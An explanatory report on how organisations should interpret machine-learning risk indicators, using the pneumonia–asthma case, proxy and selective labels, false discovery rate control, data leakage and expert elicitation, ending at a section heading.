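# Human decisions based on machine-learning indicators: who should interpret them, and how to tell causes from false positives

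## What a machine-learning indicator says and does not say

A machine-learning indicator is a score, ranking or alert that a computer model calculates from data to inform a decision about a case, such as a patient, a defendant or a loan application. Hospitals use indicators to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Schools use them to find students at risk of dropping out, and employers use them to sort job applicants. Over 60 per cent of the US population lives where courts consult a risk score before trial, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

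An indicator summarises how earlier cases with similar records turned out. It can do that accurately and still mislead the person who acts on it. A well-known example comes from a pneumonia project of the 1990s.

### How an indicator is made

The builders begin with past cases. For each one they need features, which are recorded facts about the case, and a label, which is the recorded outcome they want the model to predict. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated as inpatients at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts reviewed more than 250 recorded items and kept 46 that they knew or suspected were linked to death, such as age, heart rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and a history of asthma. The label was whether the patient died in hospital within 60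 days.

Next the builders fit the model by having a computer search for the weights, rules or curves that best reproduce the labels from the features. The pneumonia researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the patients and kept the other 4,352 for testing. One of the eight, logistic regression, gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a patient, and turns the total s into a probability of death, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, −1 gives about 27 per cent, and −2.2 about 10 per cent.

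That probability is the score. Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a case is flagged for review or action, and someone has to decide what the organisation does with flagged cases. The pneumonia researchers hoped that hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. When they set the threshold so that about 30 per cent of patients counted as likely survivors, fewer than 1.5 per cent of that group died, whichever model they used. That is fewer than 20 deaths among some 1,300 test patients. But all of these patients were treated in hospital, so the figure does not show how many would have died at home.

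People make choices at each of these steps, and the score on the screen shows none of them. The pneumonia database recorded both normal and missing findings as zero, so a model fitted to it cannot distinguish a healthy pulse from one that nobody recorded. The label could have been different too. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, a second study on other patients, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) counted as a bad outcome any death within 30 days, severe complication, or admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. They thought it likely that doctors consider more than the risk of death when choosing where to treat someone. A patient who goes into intensive care with respiratory failure and recovers has a good outcome under the first label and a bad one under the second.

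### Asthma and the risk of dying

The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which combine features in ways that people cannot easily interpret. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who lived.) A less accurate method produced rules that anyone could read, including one that linked asthma to lower risk. Among patients with pneumonia, those with a history of asthma died less often than the rest.

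The doctors on the project regarded asthma as a serious risk factor. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that they thought the rule over and judged it to be probably a true pattern. They reasoned that patients with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and that hospitals admit them at once, possibly straight to intensive care. This treatment works so well that fewer of them die. But the model was meant to pick out low-risk patients for treatment at home. It would have included asthmatics because hospital care had lowered their death rate, and sending them home would have deprived them of that care.

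The team decided against the neural network. Caruana and colleagues say they could have repaired the asthma problem, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but nobody could see what else the network had learned. For example, pregnant women might also get unusually aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find the weight responsible and change it.

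Two decades later they fitted a newer kind of readable model to the 14,199 patients. The asthma pattern reappeared, along with two that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain also had a lower predicted risk of death. The researchers suspect the same mechanism explains these patterns, and say this needs investigating before anyone edits the model.

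The predicted outcome is easy to misstate. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such models, gives it correctly in one place but elsewhere refers to a "lower risk of pneumonia" in asthmatics. Every patient in the data already had pneumonia, so the model does not predict who will catch it. The paper also resets the risk for asthma to average and calls this edit conservative, because the true risk is arguably higher.

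### Four questions about a pattern

A pattern like this one raises four separate questions: whether it is more than chance, whether it will hold elsewhere, whether it is causal, and whether the flag is correct in a particular case. The asthma pattern is more than chance and will mostly hold elsewhere. Whether it is causal is unsettled, and whether the flag is correct depends on the patient.

A flexible model will learn some patterns that are in its sample only by chance. The newer pneumonia model showed risk rising with age and then dropping above 100. Caruana and colleagues doubt the drop because very few patients were 95 or older, and the error bars at that end are wide enough to be consistent with no change. The asthma pattern is better supported, mainly because it also appeared in data unrelated to the project. *The outcome of community-acquired pneumonia in patients with chronic lung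 disease* (Dusemund, Chronis and colleagues, 2014) compared 2,700 Swiss hospital patients who had pneumonia and asthma with 2,700 pneumonia patients of the same age and sex who had no chronic lung disease. In the asthma group 1.4 per cent died in hospital, against 4.8 per cent of the others (roughly 38 people against 130), a gap that chance would very rarely produce in groups of this size.

The Swiss figures are also some evidence that the pattern holds outside the American hospitals, though it does not appear everywhere. In Spain, Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues (2014), in *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients*, followed 4,079 pneumonia patients and found similar mortality with and without asthma. But only 139 of them had asthma. At the Swiss death rates, we would expect about two deaths in such a group instead of seven, and a study with so few asthma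 patients can easily miss that difference.

Whole indicators can fail this test, as single patterns can. Liu and colleagues cite an outside validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert widely used in hospitals. In that validation, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all inpatients.

"Elsewhere" can also mean the same hospital after it changes its practice. Everyone in the original pneumonia data was an inpatient, so the records don't show how an asthmatic who stayed at home would fare.

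A pattern is causal if changing one thing would change the other. The newer pneumonia model gave a lower risk to patients whose blood urea nobody had measured, presumably because doctors skip the test for people who look well. Knowing that the test was skipped helps predict survival, but cancelling it would not save anyone. If the intensive-care explanation is right, asthma does affect survival, but only through the treatment doctors give because of it, and an admission decision changes that treatment.

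The account is plausible, but it began as the considered opinion of doctors in a meeting, and later evidence is mixed. Zein and Erzurum, in *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality*, studied American patients in hospital with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. Those with asthma had lower sepsis-related mortality, but they also went to intensive care less often (adjusted odds ratio 0.80), which is some evidence against the idea that intensive care saved them. Zein and Erzurum suspect that an asthmatic immune system may clear infections faster. Dusemund and colleagues suggest inhaled steroids and a different mix of germs as other possible explanations. They also checked heart-failure patients, who likewise have reason to seek help early, and found that they died more often than their controls (12.5 against 9.4 per cent). They read this as evidence against the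 early-care explanation, but allow that doctors may have mistaken pneumonia for heart trouble in those patients.

None of this comes from an experiment, so a confounder (a common cause that makes two things go together) could also contribute. American hospitals may have treated asthmatics differently in 1987 than in 2012. A hospital does not need to settle these questions to see that it should not send asthmatics home because of the pattern.

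The last question is for whoever is treating the patient to answer. The pneumonia data record asthma only as present or absent. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of people with severe sepsis, separates stable asthma from acute attacks. Compared with patients without asthma, those with stable asthma had 0.57 times the odds of dying in intensive care, while those in an acute attack had about four times the odds, with wide uncertainty (1.35 to 11.97). These patients were sicker than most people with pneumonia, so the numbers do not carry over directly. Still, a score built on the yes-or-no feature would lower the predicted risk equally for both groups. It could be right about asthmatics on average but badly wrong about a patient who arrives unable to finish a sentence.

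### Two things called a false positive

People use "false positive" to mean either a false discovery or a false alarm. A false discovery is a chance pattern in the data that someone mistakes for a real association. The drop in risk above age 100 is probably a false discovery. A false alarm is a flagged case that does not have the condition the flag is meant to detect.

Either can occur without the other. Suppose a hospital flags pneumonia patients as likely to die once their total reaches −1, and suppose that every pattern in the model is real and every probability exact. Of 100 patients with a total of exactly −1, about 27 die and 73 survive. Those 73 are false alarms, and no false discovery lies behind them. (How many to expect among all flagged patients depends also on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the condition.)

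A 104-year-old man's score may include the doubtful reduction for his age and still exceed the threshold because of his fever and low blood pressure. If the hospital flags him and he dies, the flag was correct, even though the model contains a false discovery.

A fresh sample of patients can expose a false discovery, but it will not get rid of false alarms from a sound model. To deal with those, someone has to examine the flagged patients, or the hospital has to raise the threshold and accept that it will miss more people in danger. In the asthma case, the pattern was real and the harm would have come from patients not being flagged, so it was neither kind of error.

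### In, on and over the loop

Someone has to ask these questions, and that person's place in the process matters. A human in the loop decides each case, as when a physician reads the score and then admits the patient or sends her home. A human on the loop monitors an automated system and intervenes when something looks wrong. For example, a senior nurse might oversee software that assigns patients to a ward or to home care by default. A human over the loop sets the rules and reviews the overall results. This could be a hospital committee that chooses the threshold, tells staff to admit asthmatics whatever their score, and reviews deaths every quarter.

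The physician in the loop can notice an acute asthma attack, but she will find it hard to notice that asthma lowers the score, because she sees one patient at a time. She may also come to follow the indicator against the evidence in front of her, which researchers call automation bias. The committee has the opposite difficulty, because a table of quarterly deaths does not show which patients were having an asthma attack. Researchers discovered the asthma rule in the 1990s because they could read the model's rules and asked the doctors about this one at the next project meeting, before anyone had used the model on a patient.

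An organisation that uses indicators therefore has two practical problems. It has to interpret the indicators, which means working out what a pattern or flag is evidence of and who is competent to say. It also has to design the decision process, including who sees the score and when, what authority they have to depart from it, and who checks the results. An organisation can solve the first problem and still fail at the second. The pneumonia doctors had a plausible explanation for the asthma rule within one meeting, but if the model had already been used to send patients home, somebody would still have needed the authority to stop its use.

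## Deciding whether the decision needs a cause or only a prediction

Some decisions need only a good forecast, so it does not matter whether the patterns in the model are causal. Others depend on what an action would change, and for those, relying on even an accurate forecast can send help to the wrong people. An organisation should work out which kind of decision it faces before it builds or buys an indicator, because the two kinds need different data and evidence.

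### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) explains the difference with two decisions about rain. Someone who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work needs to know how likely rain is. A policymaker who is considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain, which a forecast can't show.

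The same distinction can be written as a formula. Let X be the action, Y the outcome, and π the payoff, which depends on both. The gain from a little more of the action is

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is what the action is worth if the outcome stays the same. An umbrella is worth a lot in rain and nothing in sunshine, so calculating this term requires a prediction of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X is how much the action changes the outcome, which is a causal question. Umbrellas do not affect the weather, so ∂Y/∂X is zero and deciding whether to carry one requires only a prediction of rain. A rain dance is worth nothing apart from the rain it might bring, so ∂π/∂X is zero and the decision depends only on whether dancing causes rain.

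Their real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so surgery on someone who dies within the year brings pain and expense for little benefit. The researchers fitted a model to 65,395 patients on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, and tested it on another 32,695. Between one and twelve months after surgery, 4.2 per cent of all patients died, compared with 24 per cent of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. The researchers estimate that giving the highest-risk group's operations to eligible patients at median risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations across Medicare and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived, between three and four for every futile operation avoided. Someone still has to decide whether avoiding the futile operations justifies those delays.

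A rough test for other decisions follows from the formula. A prediction is enough if knowing for certain how a case would turn out without intervention would tell the decision-maker what to do. A surgeon who knew that a patient had six months to live would not replace his hip. But a caseworker who knew that a claimant would be out of work for six months would still not know whether a training course would help him.

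When a prediction is enough to make a decision, it is usually because people already know what the action does. For example, Liu and colleagues describe a Los Angeles programme that predicts who will become homeless and offers them a sizeable cash subsidy. If the subsidy prevents homelessness for nearly everyone who gets it, the programme only has to find the right people. If it works for some and not others, predicting who will become homeless is not enough.

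For this reason, most real decisions need both prediction and causal knowledge. Even the surgery example depends on causal assumptions. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them. They also used signs such as doctor's visits for joint pain to check whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from surgery, and found no clear difference.

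The same score can also be used for both kinds of decision. American courts use risk scores to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. A detained defendant cannot miss his court date, so the effect of detention on that outcome is known and the judge needs only a prediction. The score does not show whether detention would make him more likely to offend later, which is a causal question. Some courts use the same scores to assign supervised release, which can mean electronic monitoring or meetings with a counsellor. It is uncertain whether either gets people to court, so a high score does not show that supervision would help.

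Prediction problems are still important. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found large benefits at no net public cost in each case. Based on these results, they argue for more development and careful evaluation, but not necessarily for scaling up the tools they studied.

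### High risk is not high benefit

Suppose an agency has 100 places on a support programme and two groups of people who could use them, each with more than 100 members.

| | Risk of harm without help | Risk of harm with help | Harms prevented by 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Group B | 30% | 15% | 15 |

A perfectly accurate risk model ranks everyone in group A above everyone in group B. The agency prevents 5 harms if it fills its places from the top of that ranking, but 15 if it chooses the people whose risk a place would reduce most. Improving the risk model would not close this gap, because its scores are already accurate.

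Choosing by risk would work if the people at highest risk also benefited the most. If the programme cut everyone's risk by a fifth, group A's risk would fall by 12 percentage points and group B's by 6, so ranking by risk and ranking by benefit would both pick group A. An agency that allocates help by risk assumes something like this, often without checking.

The assumption failed in one American scheme. States score people who claim unemployment benefit by how long they are likely to stay on it, and require those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Black and co-authors (2003), whose results Liu and colleagues discuss, built a model that predicted time on benefit better than other states' models did. They found that predicted time on benefit was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

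Cook County, Illinois, is a less clear case. For a time, the county recommended supervised release, which there meant a form of electronic monitoring, for defendants above a risk threshold. Liu and colleagues estimate that supervision reduced missed court dates slightly more among riskier defendants, so risk was a rough guide to benefit. But the effect was also larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others, and a threshold based on risk alone doesn't account for that difference. They consider the analysis too preliminary to base policy on.

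Choosing by risk can still be reasonable. Group A is worse off, and many people think the worst-off should come first even if help does less for them. Risk is also much easier to estimate than benefit, since nobody observes the same person both with and without help. Liu and colleagues accept that such reasons can justify the choice, but want organisations to argue for it on moral grounds instead of assuming it is efficient.

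Many models predict what happens under past practice, with some people helped and others not, rather than the risk without help or the benefit of help. If caseworkers had already been helping 80 per cent of group B, the records would show a risk of 18 per cent (0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 30). If the agency concluded that group B no longer needed help and stopped helping, the risk would return to 30 per cent. The pneumonia model would have led hospitals to make the same mistake with asthmatics. A prediction can also help to bring about the outcome it forecasts, and *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that even accurate models can harm patients in this way.

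### When the label is wrong

Organisations often have no record of the thing they care about, so model builders predict a proxy instead. If the proxy is poor, the model can be wrong however well they fit it.

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's health care costs as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared Black and White patients with the same score. Their costs were similar, so the algorithm looked fair when judged against cost, but the Black patients were considerably sicker on measures of health itself, including signs of uncontrolled illness.

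Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on white patients with the same needs. The model predicted their lower costs correctly, but health systems took those costs as a sign of better health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. More data or a better algorithm would not have fixed this, because either would only have made the cost predictions more accurate.

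Those figures describe one product as it was before the study appeared, not current tools. But in 2025, Liu and colleagues still described widely deployed tools as predicting cost. Researchers now explain the choice of cost differently. Liu and colleagues reject the view that it was a naive mistake, and point out that hospitals collect much of their data to bill insurers. They suggest checking whether the conclusions about a tool hold up under several proxies.

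Other fields have the same difficulty. Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but their records show who was arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol and what people report. *Tempo* (Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues, 2025) describes a child welfare agency whose screeners were looking for children in immediate danger, while their model predicted longer-term risk from administrative records.

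### Outcomes that nobody observed

Even a label that measures the right thing can be missing for many of the cases that matter. Researchers call labels selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are observed.

Bail is the standard example. A judge sets an amount, and a defendant who cannot pay may stay in jail until trial. Nobody can then learn whether he would have come to court if released. The records of whether defendants came to court therefore cover only those whom a judge was willing to release and who could pay any bail that was set.

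Suppose 200 defendants have identical records. The judge releases 100 of them because relatives came to the hearing and promised to bring them to court, a fact that nobody records. Ten of these miss their court date. Of the 100 she detains, 40 would have missed theirs if released. A model trained on the released defendants gives all 200 a risk of 10 per cent, but their average risk if released is 25 per cent. A court that trusted the score and released everyone would expect 20 missed dates and get 50. Testing the model on other released defendants would not reveal the error, because the detained ones are missing from the test data too.

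Such models can still be useful. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that using an algorithm in bail decisions could reduce every category of crime while lowering the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. But they say such gains depend on an unbiased estimate of what would have happened under a different decision, which the records alone do not provide.

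Banks have the same gap in their data for applicants they turned down, and clinics have it for patients they never tested. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports an interview with a data scientist who was building a model to find people at risk of coeliac disease among all the patients of a general clinic. The model predicted test results well, but the data scientist then realised that the patients with test results were those who had already looked ill to a doctor. The team found no way around this and dropped the project.

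### How people choose what to predict

Unusually, someone on that project noticed the problem even though it didn't show in the accuracy figures. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. Most worked with whatever data already existed, trying one label and changing it if the results were poor. Several had a fixed minimum for accuracy (one used an AUC of 0.7), but they were more flexible about whether the label measured the right thing.

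For example, one data scientist wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with heart disease. This proved hard to predict, so the data scientist switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements already among the features. It was then unclear whether the model had found anything new. The data scientist was demonstrating a method and would have worried more about this in a clinical tool. Still, a hospital that saw only the improved accuracy would not know that the predicted outcome had changed.

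Domain experts can catch such changes if they are involved early enough. Sivaraman and colleagues built software that lets a team produce rough models quickly and show them to experts. In one case study, a team wanted to predict which home-care patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their first model, built on 7,537 patients, was weak (an AUC of 0.585), and a history of heart failure, kidney disease or cancer was enough to approximate its predictions. A pharmacy expert found this unsurprising and wanted to know about preventable readmissions, such as those of patients who had not taken their medicines. A model for kidney patients only did hardly better than chance.

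A clinical pharmacist asked whether staff would use the prediction to give the patient extra education before discharge or to conclude that home care was the wrong choice. The choice of care often depends on what insurers will pay for. In response, the team planned to include in the model whether each patient went home or to a nursing facility after hospital, and to look for the patients for whom this made the most difference.

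The experts' new plan is more useful, but it requires answering a causal question, which takes a different kind of evidence than the original question did. If doctors send frailer patients to nursing facilities, a difference in readmissions will be partly due to frailty.

Seeing accuracy figures early can also distort the choice. Guo, Gotz and Wang (2025) tested this in an experiment, reported in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*. Because experts are hard to recruit, they used 20 people from a university campus, all with some training in machine learning. Each worked alone and took the roles of both expert and data scientist. Participants combined questions from a survey of students during the Covid-19 pandemic into a label for whether the pandemic had harmed a student's academic performance or, in a separate round, their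 social and emotional life.

Every participant used two versions of the software. In one, they picked questions that seemed relevant and then saw how well a model could predict the resulting label. In the other, the software suggested labels, ranked by how well a model could predict them. With the ranked suggestions, people found it easier to arrive at a label they were satisfied with, and their labels were more predictable (an average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.77 against 0.74). But those labels covered 45 per cent of the relevant themes, against 57 per cent with the other version.

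This evidence is modest. All four measures of relevance were lower with the ranked suggestions, but only the drop in the coverage of themes was too large to attribute readily to chance. Each task lasted at most 15 minutes, and a real expert might have resisted the ranking. Still, the result fits what the interviewees described. People tend to compromise on relevance, which they have to judge for themselves, rather than on accuracy, which is given as a number.

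### What to write down before building

Liu and colleagues recommend that an organisation define the problem with the people involved before anyone looks at data. The interviews suggest that the definition will change as the work goes on. So the organisation needs a short written statement at the start, and someone who knows the subject should approve it again whenever the label changes. For the unemployment scheme described above, the statement might look like this.

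| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which new claimants must attend employment services, given that there are not enough places for all |
| Action | A required course of job-search help and training, compared with leaving the claimant to search alone |
| Outcome | The claimant finds steady work sooner |
| Proxy | Weeks on benefit, from payment records. These do not distinguish someone who found a job from someone who gave up claiming |
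| Causal claim | Yes. Choosing claimants by predicted weeks on benefit assumes that those with the longest spells gain the most from the course |

The entry for the proxy should also record whose outcomes are missing and what help people in the data had already received. If the last entry is "yes", the organisation needs evidence about the action's effect, which the model's accuracy does not provide. If the entry is "no", someone should be able to explain how the organisation already knows what the action does.

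## Checking that a pattern is not chance

Once an organisation has decided what to predict, its analysts can search past cases for patterns, but some of the patterns they find will be due to chance. The apparent drop in pneumonia deaths above age 100 was probably one of these. Wide searches produce many more chance patterns, and several common habits make them hard to notice.

### Why a wide search finds so much

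Suppose a hospital holds 1,000 facts about each patient and tests each fact separately for a link with readmission, but only 20 are truly linked to it. For each fact, an analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong in the data if no link exists. The analyst reports a finding if the p-value is below the significance level, here 5 per cent. The power of the test, here 80 per cent, is the probability that it detects a link that exists.

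The hospital will find about 16 of the 20 real links. It will also report about 49 links that do not exist, because 5 per cent of the 980 unrelated facts will pass the test by luck. About three in four of its 65 findings will therefore be false discoveries. The 5 per cent is a share of the unrelated facts, so "significant at 5 per cent" does not mean that one finding in twenty is false.

In general, let r be the share of candidates that have a real link, P the power and α the significance level. Then

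share of findings that are true = rP / (rP + (1 − r)α)

In the example this is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.049), or 25 per cent. If half of the candidates had a real link, it would be 94 per cent. The number of candidates does not appear in the formula. A wide search increases the share of findings that are false by lowering r, since people usually test the plausible candidates first. The clinicians on the pneumonia project raised r when they discarded most of the recorded items before anyone fitted a model.

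A stricter significance level also reduces false discoveries, but it lowers the power. At 0.1 per cent, the hospital would expect only one false discovery. If the power dropped to 50 per cent, the hospital would find 10 of the real links instead of 16.

### Limiting the share of false discoveries

Nobody knows r in advance, so an analyst cannot use the formula to choose a significance level. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a procedure that needs only the p-values. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. With m tests and a tolerated false share q, the analyst takes four steps:

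1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, and call the kth one p(k).
2. Calculate a limit of kq/m for each.
3. Find the largest k for which p(k) ≤ kq/m.
4. Accept the k smallest p-values as findings, or none if no p-value meets its limit.

Here is the procedure for ten tests and a tolerated share of 5 per cent.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit kq/m | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
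| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.046 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.035 | No |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.040 | No |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | No |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.050 | No |

The largest rank whose p-value is within its limit is 4, so the analyst accepts the first four, including the third, even though its p-value is above its own limit. Without any correction, the analyst would have accepted six. With the stricter Bonferroni method, which compares every p-value with q/m (0.005 here) to make even one false discovery unlikely, the analyst would have accepted two.

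The 5 per cent is an average over many such studies, so any one list can contain a larger share of false findings. *Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control* explains that the guarantee holds if the tests are independent or depend on each other in a particular positive way.

Features in real records are often strongly correlated, as when several blood tests all reflect how well the kidneys work. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* tested the procedure on simulated and real DNA data in which there was nothing to find. The procedure correctly produced no findings in more than 95 per cent of the datasets, but in the rest it sometimes flagged as many as 20 per cent of all features. A long list of correlated findings may therefore result from a single chance pattern.

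### When the test data leak

Many machine-learning models do not produce a p-value for each feature. Their builders guard against chance by setting some cases aside before training and measuring the model's accuracy on them. A pattern that exists only by luck in the training cases will not recur in the held-out cases, so it cannot improve accuracy there. This check works only if the model has learned nothing from the held-out cases and uses only information that would be available in practice. Violating either condition is a form of data leakage.

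In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) sort eight types of leakage into three groups. In the first, training and test cases mix, for example because an analyst chose the features using all the cases before setting some aside for testing. In the second, a feature stands in for the outcome, as when a model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs. In the third, the test cases don't represent the cases that the claim is about. For example, a model meant for new patients will look more accurate than it is if its builders test it on other images of the patients they trained it on.

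Leakage is widespread in research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts come from separate reviews that used different methods, so they do not show what share of all papers is affected.

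The two researchers also examined work on predicting civil wars and identified 12 papers that had shared complete data and code. They found errors in four, the same four that claimed complex models did better than logistic regression. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three and fell from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* gives another example, a 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* that had been cited over 600 times before anyone found the leak.

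American hospitals finalise diagnostic billing codes only after a patient has left or died, so a model that uses them to predict death in hospital has a leak: it relies on information that doctors do not have during treatment. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained such models on these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions to one medical centre. They divided the data by date and kept patients from the training set out of the test set. The models still reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98, with the help of codes such as cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The 20 codes most strongly linked to death in one of the models all passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure too, because the link is real even though it is useless for prediction.

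Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 92 published studies that used the same family of databases to predict events within a single admission. In 37 of them, the researchers used such codes, although the databases' documentation warns against it. To prevent this, Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance and checking when the hospital's system stored each feature. That requires someone who knows how staff fill in the records.

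### Testing too often

An analyst can also wear out a test set by using it repeatedly. Suppose ten models are equally good, but the measured AUC of each is off by about 0.02 in either direction, independently of the others. The best of the ten will look about 0.03 better than it is, simply because the analyst picked the luckiest. (With related models the errors are similar, and the effect is smaller.)

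Roth's *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured such effects on 2,047 datasets. Choosing the best of ten models by their test results raised the AUC by 0.040 on average, compared with picking one at random. Part of this gain is real, since the best of ten usually is better than a random one. Many models also depend on a random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. Reporting the best of ten seeds added 0.045 in one of Roth's experiments but only 0.016 in another, which used random forests, so the size of this effect is uncertain. It is mostly a danger with small samples, as it was 0.137 with 50 cases and 0.005 with 10,000.

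An error of 0.04 in AUC can change a decision. If a team requires an AUC of at least 0.7, a model with a true AUC of 0.67 could pass by luck.

Other mistakes matter less than textbooks suggest. Roth found almost no effect from rescaling the features using all the data before setting the test cases aside. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) found the same on eight datasets, but found larger effects when test outcomes or test cases were used in training. Choosing features using all the data added 1.9 percentage points to the AUC, and copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data added 1.5. Replacing each category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of its members added 2.4 points when the average included test cases. This rose to 5.9 points with about two cases per category, because each test case's outcome then made up much of its category's average.

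Both are single-author studies of mostly standard datasets, and an organisation should not treat their averages as an upper limit. Sharma did not test the use of features recorded after the outcome, which is the error in the billing-code models. Evidence on deployed or published models is harder to interpret. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) attributes 6 to 24 per cent of extra accuracy to leakage, but it compares different studies, which may differ in other ways.

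Analysts also choose the label, the cases to exclude and the measure of success. Five labels, three rules for exclusion and two measures make 30 possible analyses. If there were no real pattern and each analysis had an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 79 per cent of the time. Real analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure is lower, but readers of a report that shows only the successful analysis cannot tell that there were 29 others. These choices affect results. In Roth's datasets, changing the measure of accuracy changed the ranking of the models 31 per cent of the time.

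### Experts who confirm noise

People often ask domain experts to tell real patterns from chance ones, because an expert can judge whether a link makes sense. Her judgement is a weaker check if she has already seen what the model found.

Suppose a model puts the probability that a feature matters at 70 per cent. The team shows this figure to an expert who has no view of her own, and she agrees with it. If the team then enters her 70 per cent into the model as independent evidence, it multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by 7 to 3, and the estimate rises to 84 per cent. She has added no information, so the team has counted the same sample twice, along with any noise in it.

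Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, tested this by asking 45 students and researchers to judge how likely each of 70 keywords was to help predict the star rating in a review of a kitchen product. Participants answered with sliders, which started at zero for 23 people and, for the other 22, at the estimates of a model trained on 500 reviews. The researchers added the answers to the model and measured its error on 4,649 other reviews.

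| Input to the model | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No human answers | 1.835 |
| Answers from people who did not see the estimates | 1.749 |
| Answers from people who saw the estimates | 1.744 |
| The same answers, after correction for what people had seen | 1.705 |

The correction divides the odds a person gives by the odds she was shown. In the example above, this leaves 1 to 1, which is no evidence either way. The correction improved the predictions for all 22 people.

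The answers helped about equally in both groups, so the experiment does not show that seeing the estimates made the model worse. The double counting only prevented the team from improving further. Everyday words in product reviews are also an easy subject, and a physician judging an unfamiliar blood marker might rely on the model more or less. But the correction needs an exact figure from both the model and the person, so it cannot remove the influence of a pattern on a doctor who sees it in a meeting and then thinks of a reason for it.

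The doctors explained the asthma rule after they had seen it, so their explanation, however sensible, was weak evidence that the pattern was more than chance.

### Writing expectations down first

The remedy is to record what experts expect before showing them any results. For each important feature, an expert writes down whether she expects it to raise or lower the risk, roughly by how much, and how sure she is. The organisation dates the record and keeps it unchanged. If the model agrees with the record, that supports the pattern being real, because she could not have taken her answer from the model.

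Disagreement between a prediction and the model's result is also useful. The pneumonia doctors would presumably have written that asthma raises the risk of death, so the model's opposite result would have stood out without anyone having to notice it in a list of rules. This would not have shown that the pattern was chance, but the doctors would have known to investigate it. The team should treat any pattern that nobody predicted as a candidate to test on new data, even if someone can immediately explain it.

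Analysts can also record their own choices in advance: the label, the exclusions, the measure of success and the number of models they intend to try. Roth wrote down the expected results of 13 experiments before collecting data and reports that 10 came out as predicted. In one that did not, Roth had expected a method of combining models to inflate the results, but it slightly lowered them.

### Stronger and weaker tests on new data

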